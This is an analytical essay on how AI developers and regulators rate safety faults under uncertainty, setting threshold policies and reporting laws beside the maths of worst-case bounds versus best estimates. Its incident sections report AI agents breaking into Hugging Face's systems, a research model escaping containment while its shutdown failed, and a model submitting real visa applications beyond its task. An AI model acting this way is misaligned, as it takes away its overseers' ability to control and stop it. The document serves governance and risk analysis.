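Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the public much the same. A colleague couldn't say for sure that the agent was dangerous, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking, a version of its next main model, the same classification for the same reason.

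OpenAI did not apply the same precaution to computer security. The agent performed about as well as o3 on the security tests, and the company classified it as below High, even though it considered those results lower bounds too. It treated biology differently because capability there had been rising towards the threshold.

### How far this carries over to faults

These decisions support presuming that a model is dangerous when it is near a threshold and its developer can't yet tell which side it is on. The presumption leads to a known set of safeguards, which the developer can remove once it has better evidence, such as from further testing.

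Rating a fault in a safeguard differs from classifying a model because the rating depends partly on what has already happened. If a filter was off for three weeks, more tests can show what the model would have answered but not who asked, though logs might show that if they exist. The response to a rating is also less predictable. A model classified as High gets the safeguards for High, whereas a severe rating for a filter gap could lead to anything from an urgent repair to withdrawing the model. A developer also classifies a few models a year but may find hundreds of faults, so presuming that uncertain faults are severe could be a much larger burden.

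The classification still matters when rating a fault, because it limits how much harm the fault could have caused. If a model can't help a novice make a weapon, switching off the filter that blocks such help adds little risk. So the auditor needs to know whether "High" means that the model has the capability or that the developer couldn't rule it out. An auditor who takes a precautionary classification as fact and also assumes the worst about the users is treating uncertainty about the model as evidence about the fault.

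Anthropic's ASL-3 report has a short passage on rating jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic planned to sort jailbreaks by severity and strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks, depending partly on the assessed threat. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many dangerous requests, because making a weapon takes a long series of answers. It was less concerned about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, since an attacker would gain little from them. Anthropic was therefore precautionary about the model but distinguished between jailbreaks by their likely effect. The report doesn't explain how to rate a jailbreak whose effect is unknown.

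### The developers' current rules

Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous capability. In October 2024 it dropped this requirement because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

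The new rule, that a model had to be sufficiently far from a threshold, became hard to apply as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore classified the model according to its best judgment, but still did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

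Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" around its preset thresholds (*Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy*, 2026). Under the current version, 3.4, the company publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards and on whether the benefits justify it. It no longer specifies safeguards for future capabilities. Instead, it recommends that any developer near a threshold make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

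That is still a demanding standard, but Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry and doesn't commit to meeting it alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It commits to delaying its work in some situations, for instance if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and can't yet argue that they are safe.

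The newer reports rely more on estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses its headings to rate the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Expected harm is a mean, but a reader can't convert "low" into a number or compare it with another developer's "low".

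GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considered it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not keep. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its researchers also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the reports still depended largely on what the company said about itself.

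In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (EU), alongside its Preparedness Framework. By August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It continued to act before its models had clearly crossed a threshold. It tightened controls in June as its models neared the top level for biology, and slowed a release in August when a model approached the top level for computer security, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

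Google DeepMind builds a margin into its testing schedule. Its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines critical capability levels and sets earlier alert thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company has to prepare a response. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists the intention not to underestimate what a model can do as a common element, and alert thresholds are one form of it. They help catch a capability early but do not help rate a fault that has already occurred.

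Developers can also pause without deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy had stated since April that the company could pause even when no rule required it to.

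### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. They estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, in words or numbers, and compare the estimate with their own criteria for acceptable risk. The comparison must include a safety margin.

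The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment missed something, and that the safeguards fail because someone gets around them or switches them off. The Code also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. It therefore combines the two policies by having the developer make an estimate and then add caution when making a decision.

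When the NRC took a similar approach to emergency cooling in 1988, it specified a figure of 95%, but the Code requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk. Two developers with the same evidence could therefore choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

The Code provides no scale for rating faults, but its margin suggests one way to think about them. If a developer allowed for a filter being off some of the time, a three-week gap may fall within what it already accepted. If it assumed the filter would always work, its assessment was wrong, even if nobody misused the model during the gap.

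### What developers have to report

Under most reporting laws, the duty to report begins when harm has occurred. These laws could have dealt with uncertain faults by requiring developers to report anything that might have caused serious harm.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as a death or serious damage to property. The harm must have happened, but a company with a high-risk AI system has to report it once there is a reasonable likelihood that the system was responsible, without waiting for proof. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model, as serious incidents.

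California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The likelihood of harm therefore affects the reporting deadline, but in most cases it doesn't determine whether developers must report.

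New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered critical failures of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Legislators then amended the act to follow California's law more closely. Its definition of a critical safety incident is now largely the same as California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report one.

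In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices that defines an incident very differently. Under this definition, an incident occurs when an AI agent, meaning an AI system that can act on its own towards a goal, takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's controls or policies.

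| Rule | What counts | Actual, likely or possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, serious damage and other listed harms | Actual harm, with a likely link to the AI system |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Actual harm, or a breach that could lead to it |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Actual harm in three, possible harm in one |
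| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | Mostly actual harm |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls | Neither actual nor likely harm needed |

These differences affected a case in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials considered the incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

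A less dramatic case shows the gap more clearly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. The episode caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act and doesn't fit California's four categories, but it would probably count under the agencies' definition because the model had gone beyond its task on a live government website. Anthropic reported it voluntarily. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately.

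The invented filter gap would fall outside most of these definitions because no one knows of any harm, the model deceived nobody, and no agent exceeded its instructions. The first version of New York's law might have covered it if the gap demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A reporting threshold isn't a rating, so an event that nobody has to report may still be serious. But thresholds based on harm leave overseers with little of the information about near-misses that they would need to make better estimates.

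### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. Earlier in June, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October, describes the withdrawal order and its context.

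Anthropic had already been cautious that month in releasing a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for computer security. Its head of product management called the company "deliberately more conservative" about the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The government's order went much further and removed both models from use.

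Officials may have withdrawn the models completely because they were planning for the worst case, but they would also have had reason to do so if their best estimate of the risk was high. The models' return after 19 days doesn't settle the question, because officials might have learned that the risk was lower than they feared, or Anthropic might have reduced it. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would need the risk estimates from June 12 and July 1 and a list of what changed in between.

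The government's wider framework has not made such comparisons easier. Axios reported that the framework, as officials described it to companies in August, referred to sufficient national risk without defining it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. According to Lawfare's analysis, the government had created a licensing system in practice. That criticism concerns how the government used its power and does not settle whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the order.

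### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, after a model escaped containment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported during the pause that an internal research model had got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet, and that the mechanism for shutting it down had failed. The Next Web had counted at least three earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents from test environments over three weeks that summer, including the one that reached Hugging Face, but safeguards had been deliberately lowered in those cases. In August, the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its controls.

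If OpenAI had rated only what this model did with its access, it could have stopped one training run and repaired one fault. Stopping the other runs makes sense if they might have had the same weakness, or if their shutdown mechanisms might have failed too. The breadth of the pause therefore fits a plausible worst case about the controls. But OpenAI could also have justified the pause with a best estimate, because after several escapes in a few months, it was reasonable to estimate a high risk of another.

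In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of their most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. It resumed work on October 1. Later that month it announced that it would no longer give its most advanced models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

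In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the changes. OpenAI's strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are large changes after one escape, and they suggest that OpenAI found more than a single faulty setting. That supports the decision to pause, but it is the judgment of the company that made the decision. GovAI criticized the Hugging Face case because a voluntary investigation of limited scope left important questions unanswered. The same criticism would apply to any developer's account of its own incident.

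Two weeks after the pause ended, the three US agencies published practices that include a similar step, advising developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume its activity. Developers can follow that advice without first agreeing on how much harm the escape might have caused.

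## How far apart can a conservative bound and a best estimate be?

An auditor rating the filter gap might not know the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten, and would have to multiply that guess by others just as rough. The result can fall in almost any band. Much of the spread comes from which average raters use as the best estimate, and from whether they calculate a bound on the whole product or multiply bounds on its factors. Raters often leave both choices unstated.

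### Risks known only to within a factor

People often describe an uncertain risk in terms like "1 in 100, give or take a factor of ten", meaning that the true figure could as easily be ten times higher as ten times lower. A common model for this kind of uncertainty is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The quantity itself has most of its probability bunched at low values, with a long tail of high ones.

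Two numbers describe a lognormal distribution: its median and *s*, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The other figures follow from them:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{s^2/2}$$

$$\text{95th percentile} = \text{median} \times e^{1.645s}$$

The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, *s* is about 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. The mean is higher because a value ten times the median raises the average far more than a value a tenth of the median lowers it.

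The mean rises with *s*, but the median does not depend on it. An analyst who keeps the same central guess but becomes less sure of it should therefore report a higher mean. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, recommends the mean because it moves towards the higher percentiles as uncertainty grows, without anyone having to add a margin.

The model also makes multiplication easy, because the product of independent lognormal quantities is lognormal. Its median is the product of their medians, and its *s*² is the sum of theirs. One drawback is that a lognormal quantity has no upper limit, so the model gives a little weight to probabilities above 1. This matters only when the uncertainty is very large.

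### The filter gap in numbers

Suppose the auditor breaks the risk from the three-week filter gap into three inputs and treats them as independent. All the numbers are invented. For each input, the auditor thinks the 95th percentile is ten times the median.

| Input | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by capable attackers that a working filter would have stopped | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1 |
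| Chance that an attempt passes the remaining safeguards | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| Chance of severe harm after that | 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.01 |

A median of 0.1 attempts means roughly one attempt for every ten such gaps. Multiplying the three inputs gives the risk that the gap added, for which *s* is about 2.4. The auditor could report any of these figures:

| Figure | Added risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|
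| Most likely value | 3 in a billion | Green |
| Median | 1 in a million | Green |
| Mean | 1.9 in 100,000 | Yellow |
| 95th percentile of the product | 5.4 in 100,000 | Yellow |
| Product of the three 95th percentiles | 1 in 1,000 | Red |

The colours come from reactor findings and are only illustrative here, since the limits that define them concern damage to a reactor's core. The median is exactly at the upper limit for Green, and the NRC counts a value at the limit as Green.

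Two auditors could agree on every input and still rate this finding two colours apart, each using a "best estimate", if one reports the median and the other reports the mean, which is nineteen times higher. The mean is arguably not neutral, because under the auditors' distribution the true risk has only an 11% chance of exceeding it. But it reflects the rare high values that account for most of the expected harm. The median would be the same however high those values were.

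The NRC uses the mean for reactors. According to *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the mean falls between about the 70th and 80th percentiles in typical reactor risk assessments. A lognormal distribution with its mean in that range has a 95th percentile roughly six to sixteen times its median. In the filter case, the 95th percentile is 54 times the median and the mean is at the 89th percentile, so the choice between median and mean matters more than it usually does for a reactor.

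The mean and the 95th percentile of the product are much closer together. They differ by a factor of less than three, and both are Yellow. For any lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean rises with *s* to a maximum of about 3.9, then falls. On a scale whose bands each span a factor of ten, the 95th percentile can therefore be at most one colour above the mean.

Other distributions allow a larger gap, but the 95th percentile of any risk is at most twenty times its mean. If a risk had a 5% chance of being more than twenty times its mean, those outcomes alone would contribute more than the whole mean, which is impossible. A rater whose bound is hundreds of times the mean has chosen a percentile well above the 95th, perhaps without realising it.

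### Multiplying bounds

The Red rating in the filter case comes from multiplying the three inputs' 95th percentiles, which gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. Each percentile looks like a modest precaution, since the auditor thinks the input has a 5% chance of being higher. But the true risk would reach 1 in 1,000 only if the inputs were very high together. The chance of exceeding that figure is only about 1 in 460, so it is near the 99.8th percentile of the product. It is 18 times the product's 95th percentile and 53 times its mean.

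This is compounding, and it gets worse quickly as the number of inputs grows. If every input has a 95th percentile ten times its median, the figures are:

| Number of inputs | 95th percentile of the product | Product of the 95th percentiles | Where that product falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times the median | 10 times the median | 95th percentile |
| 2 | 26 times | 100 times | 99th percentile |
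| 3 | 54 times | 1,000 times | 99.8th percentile |
| 5 | 172 times | 100,000 times | 99.99th percentile |

The second column grows slowly because independent errors partly cancel. When one input is higher than expected, another is often lower. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* gives a shortcut for the calculation. If three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the auditor raises ten to the power of the square root of three, which gives a combined factor of about 54. Multiplying the bounds is equivalent to raising ten to the power of three, which gives 1,000.

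According to *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994), multiplying the upper percentiles of independent inputs always gives a higher percentile of the risk than the one chosen for the inputs. The difference depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. Conservatism compounds less when one input is far more uncertain than the rest. For example, if one input's 95th percentile is 100 times its median and two others' are only twice theirs, multiplying the three gives 400 times the median risk, while the 95th percentile of the risk is about 111 times the median. The overstatement is less than fourfold, compared with eighteenfold in the filter case.

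The best-known complaint about compounding was about cancer regulation. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for choosing the higher estimate at step after step. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, no single step looks extreme, but the result is 32 times the expected risk.

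Some of the EPA's steps raised its risk estimates by much more than a factor of two. To convert a dose for a mouse into an equivalent dose for a person, an assessor could compare body weights or surface areas. The agency used surface area, which gave a risk about 13 times higher than using body weight. For a key term in its formula, it also used the highest value that the data could not rule out at the 95% confidence level. That usually doubled or tripled the estimate, and sometimes raised it by several powers of ten.

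Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. The analysts considered only two alternatives for each of three choices: using mouse or rat data, scaling doses from animals to humans by body weight or surface area, and assuming a straight or curved relationship between dose and cancer. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could tell which combination was best, but the EPA's usual procedure would have selected the one with the highest estimate. A lognormal distribution is a poor model for such a case because the uncertainty is mostly about which theory is right. Calculating a mean would require assigning a probability to each theory.

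One remedy is to be conservative about only some of the inputs. The Safety Case Forum recommends using values near the 95th percentile for a few inputs, typically two, and means for the rest. In the filter case, that gives 2.7 in 10,000, which is still Red and five times the 95th percentile of the product. With only one input at its 95th percentile and the other two at their means, the result is 7 in 100,000, which is Yellow and close to the correct figure. The rule was meant for calculations where nobody can work out the combined uncertainty. An auditor who has a distribution for each input doesn't need the rule, because they can calculate the 95th percentile of the product directly.

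### When inputs rise together

All these figures assume that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful here, as it is in most current models of AI risk. More skilled attackers would be more likely both to get past the remaining safeguards and to cause severe harm afterwards. If the model is more useful for weapons work than it appeared in testing, all three inputs could be higher.

Even moderate correlation between the inputs changes the rating. If the logarithms of each pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile of the product rises from 5.4 in 100,000 to 2.8 in 10,000, and both it and the mean become Red. If the logarithms are perfectly correlated, the 95th percentile is exactly 1 in 1,000, the figure that looked exaggerated before, and the mean is even higher. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a product of bounds as excessive without some reason to believe that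 the inputs are independent.

Reactor analysts face the same problem, as the earlier example of two valves showed. In a similar example from Drouin and colleagues, treating the estimates as independent understates the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of about fifty. Reactor analysts can easily correct this by having the computer draw one value for the shared failure rate and apply it to both valves.

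An AI auditor would have to guess the correlation too. Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the inputs and multiplies them, can make a result look rigorous while assuming that correlations are zero. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that this can produce overly optimistic conclusions, though it also says that traditional worst-case analysis is widely regarded as fundamentally flawed. For the filter gap, an auditor could at least report the mean both with independent inputs and with inputs that rise together. This would show that the mean could be Yellow or Red, which is more informative than reporting either colour alone.

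### Finkel's defence of high estimates

A committee of the US National Research Council considered the dispute over the EPA's methods in the early 1990s. Some members wanted the agency to choose the more cautious of the scientifically plausible assumptions. Finkel (1994) set out their argument in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, but the full committee did not endorse it.

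The gap is partly mathematical. Finkel regards the mean as the lowest acceptable estimate, even for a decision-maker with no preference for caution, and calls anything lower "anti-conservative". If the standard error of an estimate is a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. If it is a factor of 25, the mean nearly equals the 95th percentile, so a figure that looks like a cautious bound may be no higher than the mean.

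These factors describe one standard deviation, so they imply more uncertainty than a distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. In the filter case, one standard deviation of the product is a factor of about 11, close to the first of Finkel's examples. An auditor who chose the 75th percentile to be conservative would report 5 in a million, which is rated White and is only about a quarter of the mean.

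Finkel uses the same mathematics to answer the objection that conservative bounds compound. If the 95th percentile of each input is close to or below its mean, multiplying 95th percentiles does not overstate the mean of the product, and may understate it. This is correct, but it requires every input to be enormously uncertain. A lognormal input's 95th percentile equals its mean only when both are about 220 times the median. In the filter case, the 95th percentile is ten times the median, so each bound is almost four times the mean, and multiplying three of them overstates the mean of the product 53-fold. Finkel's reply also doesn't apply to the example of five doubled factors, because Nichols and Zeckhauser doubled expected values, which are already means.

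The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Finkel also distinguishes prudence from misestimation. An assessor who deliberately reports a 95th percentile is being prudent, and a critic who wants a lower one is objecting to a value judgment. But if the assessor means to report a 95th percentile and produces a 99.9th, that is a mistake regardless of how much caution is appropriate. By that standard, 1 in 1,000 is a mistake if the auditor treats the inputs as independent and labels it a 95th percentile.

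Finkel distinguishes the level of conservatism from the amount, which people confuse when they call an estimate "too conservative". The *level* is how unlikely the true risk is to exceed the estimate. The *amount* is the difference between the estimate and a central figure, such as the mean. For example, physicists might put the speed of light at 186,300 miles per second, with a 99th percentile of 186,301. Using the 99th percentile gives a high level of conservatism, but the amount is only one mile per second. When uncertainty is large, even a modest level can add a large amount.

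An overseer can therefore keep the level fixed while the amount shrinks as evidence improves. In the filter case, for example, new tests and logs might leave the medians unchanged but reduce each 95th percentile from ten times the median to twice the median.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Mean | 19 in a million | 1.3 in a million |
| 95th percentile | 54 in a million | 3.3 in a million |
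| Difference between the last two | 35 in a million | 2 in a million |

The level is 95% both times, but the amount falls by more than nine-tenths. The mean and the 95th percentile both drop from Yellow to White. In practice, new evidence would probably move the medians too, and could raise the rating. But the example shows that an overseer who rates by the mean also responds to uncertainty, since the first rating was high partly because so little was known.

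A percentile can be misleading when the uncertainty is about a single yes-or-no question. Suppose the gap added a risk of 2 in 10,000 if the model can help a novice make a weapon, and none if it can't. If the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that it can, the mean is 2 in 100,000, which is Yellow. The 95th percentile is 2 in 10,000, which is Red, and the median is zero. If the auditor lowers the chance to 4%, the mean falls to 8 in a million, which is White, but the 95th percentile drops to zero. The bound is now lower than the mean, although the plausible worst case hasn't changed. Finkel points out that calculating the mean in such cases requires first estimating the high value, so even an overseer who rates by best estimates has to study the worst case.

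### A bound from a single doubt

Everything so far requires a distribution for each input, and experts often can't supply one. They may only be able to say they are 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to get a bound from that one statement.

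The problem arose in the early 1990s, during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software-based main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the plant's wider safety case found that once in 1,000 demands would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, part of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident in the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain. They examine when that is justified.

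Let *y* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the doubt, meaning the probability that the true rate is higher than *y*. The expert has said nothing else, so the most pessimistic reading puts all the probability at the worst points that the statement allows. With probability 1 − *x*, the safeguard fails at exactly the rate *y*. With probability *x*, it always fails. The chance that it fails on the next attempt is therefore at most

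$$(1 - x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

If an expert has 5% doubt about a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the conservative bound is about 5.1%, and almost all of that comes from the doubt. If the claimed rate were 1 in a million, the bound would still be about 5%. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

This figure is an upper limit on the mean, an unusual combination of the two policies. The expert makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the true mean can't be higher unless the expert's confidence was misplaced. But Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. Even among experts who doubt a safeguard, few seriously think it might fail every time.

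Successful tests reduce the bound quickly because they make total failure implausible. Suppose an expert is 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. The bound starts at about 5%, then drops to 1.3% after one successful demand and to just under 0.09% after fifty. However many tests the system passes, the bound can't fall below the claimed 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) unless the expert makes a further claim, such as giving some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for simple software whose correctness engineers have formally checked, but it is hard to defend for a filter that interprets free text.

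The bound also applies only to the next demand. Suppose an auditor wants to know the chance that a safeguard will stop a hundred attempts in a row, and again has 5% doubt about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Treating each attempt as an independent 5.1% risk gives a chance of only 0.5%. But even if the most pessimistic assumption is made, that there is a 5% chance the safeguard always fails, there is still a 95% chance that its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Its chance of stopping all hundred attempts is then about 86%. The first figure is too low because it counts the 5% doubt separately for each attempt, when the doubt is about whether the same safeguard is good or bad throughout.

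Test results count only if testers select the demands as they would occur in use and notice every failure. A reactor's protection system comes reasonably close to meeting the first condition, because engineers can simulate the kinds of accident it has to handle. A request filter is further from meeting it, because attackers choose their requests to get past the filter and can keep rephrasing them until one works. Fifty blocked requests from an ordinary test set would therefore justify a much smaller reduction in the bound than fifty demands that the protection system handled correctly.

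## Does a costlier error on one side justify rating high?

Most people who favour rating high argue that missing a serious fault can do far more harm than responding to a harmless one, so an auditor who doesn't know which kind they have found should lean towards the serious end.

Finkel defends this reasoning with the example of a traveller who has a plane to catch and doesn't know whether she will find no queue at the ticket counter or a 20-minute one. She would rather arrive early than miss the plane, so she allows 20 minutes. Finkel finds it hard to believe that she would ask for a best estimate somewhere in between. He adds that this kind of caution doesn't imply any particular monetary value for a life. Even if a society agreed on that value, it would still have to decide, whenever a risk is uncertain, whether it would rather spend too much or lose too many lives.

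A needless response can also kill people, so the claim that a miss does more harm needs checking in each case. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) criticise the US Food and Drug Administration for worrying much more about approving a dangerous drug than about withholding a useful one. If someone considers a death caused by a drug 1.5 times as bad as a death the drug could have prevented, they would only just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving the patient and a 10% chance of killing them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would weigh both deaths equally, which maximises the patient's chance of survival. A stricter filter on an AI model could likewise delay vaccine research, though an epidemic would probably be far worse.

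### The quantile rule

A short derivation shows how far the rating should lean. Suppose that underestimating a risk costs *k* times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. The auditor has a probability distribution for the true risk but has to report a single number. Let *F* be the probability that the true risk is below that number. If the auditor raises the number by one small step, this saves *k* units of cost when the true risk is higher and wastes one unit when it is lower. The step is worth taking as long as *k*(1 − *F*) is greater than *F*, so the auditor should stop when they are equal:

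$$k(1-F) = F, \quad \text{which gives} \quad F = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The best single number is therefore the *k*/(*k* + 1) quantile. For the invented filter gap, with independent inputs, the rule gives these ratings:

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Quantile to report | Added risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile (median) | 1 in a million | Green |
| 3 | 75th percentile | 5 in a million | White |
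| 19 | 95th percentile | 5.4 in 100,000 | Yellow |
| 99 | 99th percentile | 2.8 in 10,000 | Red |

The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a rating how much worse the rater is treating underestimating than overestimating. The mean of the filter gap's risk falls at the 89th percentile, so it is the right rating for someone who thinks underestimating is about 8 times as bad as overestimating. An auditor who multiplies the three inputs' 95th percentiles is acting as though underestimating were about 460 times as bad, and few auditors who do this could justify that ratio.

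The traveller's choice fits the rule too. If each minute late is nine times as bad for her as each minute early, she should plan for the 90th percentile. That means allowing the full 20 minutes if the chance of a queue is above 10% and no extra time if it is below, but never an amount in between.

*k* compares the costs of two errors of equal size, one that underestimates the probability of harm and one that overestimates it. Suppose severe harm would cost $10 billion. Underestimating its probability by 1 in a million leaves $10,000 of expected loss unaddressed. If overestimating it by the same amount leads to $2,000 of needless work, *k* is only 5. Comparing the cost of an epidemic with the cost of a repair gives a ratio in the millions, so *k* is easily overstated this way.

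If overstating and understating the risk are equally bad, the rule gives the median, but the mean is usually better for planning. The rule minimises only the average penalty for misstating the risk, when that penalty is proportional to the error. Someone deciding whether a response is worthwhile needs the expected harm, which depends on the mean.

### Should the costs go into the estimate or the decision?

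Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that some outcomes may deserve extra weight, but they would apply it to the decision, not to the estimate. If one reading programme works better for poor students and another for average ones, a school that cares most about the poor students should value their progress more highly, but it has no reason to exaggerate how well their programme works. Similarly, someone may sensibly pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, an expected loss of $100, without believing that a fire is likely.

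Their main example compares two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people per year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it causes cancer in 1 in 1,000. Someone who rates both at their plausible worst case will consider B ten times as dangerous. But 5% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 20,000, so B carries half the risk of A, and a person who chooses A to be safe doubles their chance of cancer. Disliking risk doesn't change this, because the possible outcomes are the same with both chemicals and only the chance of cancer differs.

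An overseer can act as cautiously as the possible losses require without exaggerating the probability that a fault is serious. Suppose responding to a fault means a loss of 1 unit, missing a serious fault means a loss of 50, and responding would prevent that whole loss. If *p* is the probability that the fault is serious, doing nothing leads to an average loss of 50*p*. Responding is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 2%. An overseer who follows this rule will respond to some faults that are almost certainly not serious.

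The overseer's 2% threshold already accounts for the harm of a miss, so an auditor who also raises the estimate counts that harm twice. If auditors report ten times their best estimate and the overseer keeps the 2% threshold, the overseer will respond whenever the best estimate is above 0.2%. That is the threshold for a miss that does 500 units of harm, which nobody chose as the figure to use.

Different responses also need different thresholds. If reading the logs costs 0.1 units and withdrawing the model costs 20, and each would prevent the whole loss, the thresholds are 0.2% and 40%. An estimate of 4% therefore justifies reading the logs but not withdrawing the model. An auditor who reports "severe" instead of 4%, because the finding justifies reading the logs, may mislead someone deciding whether to withdraw the model.

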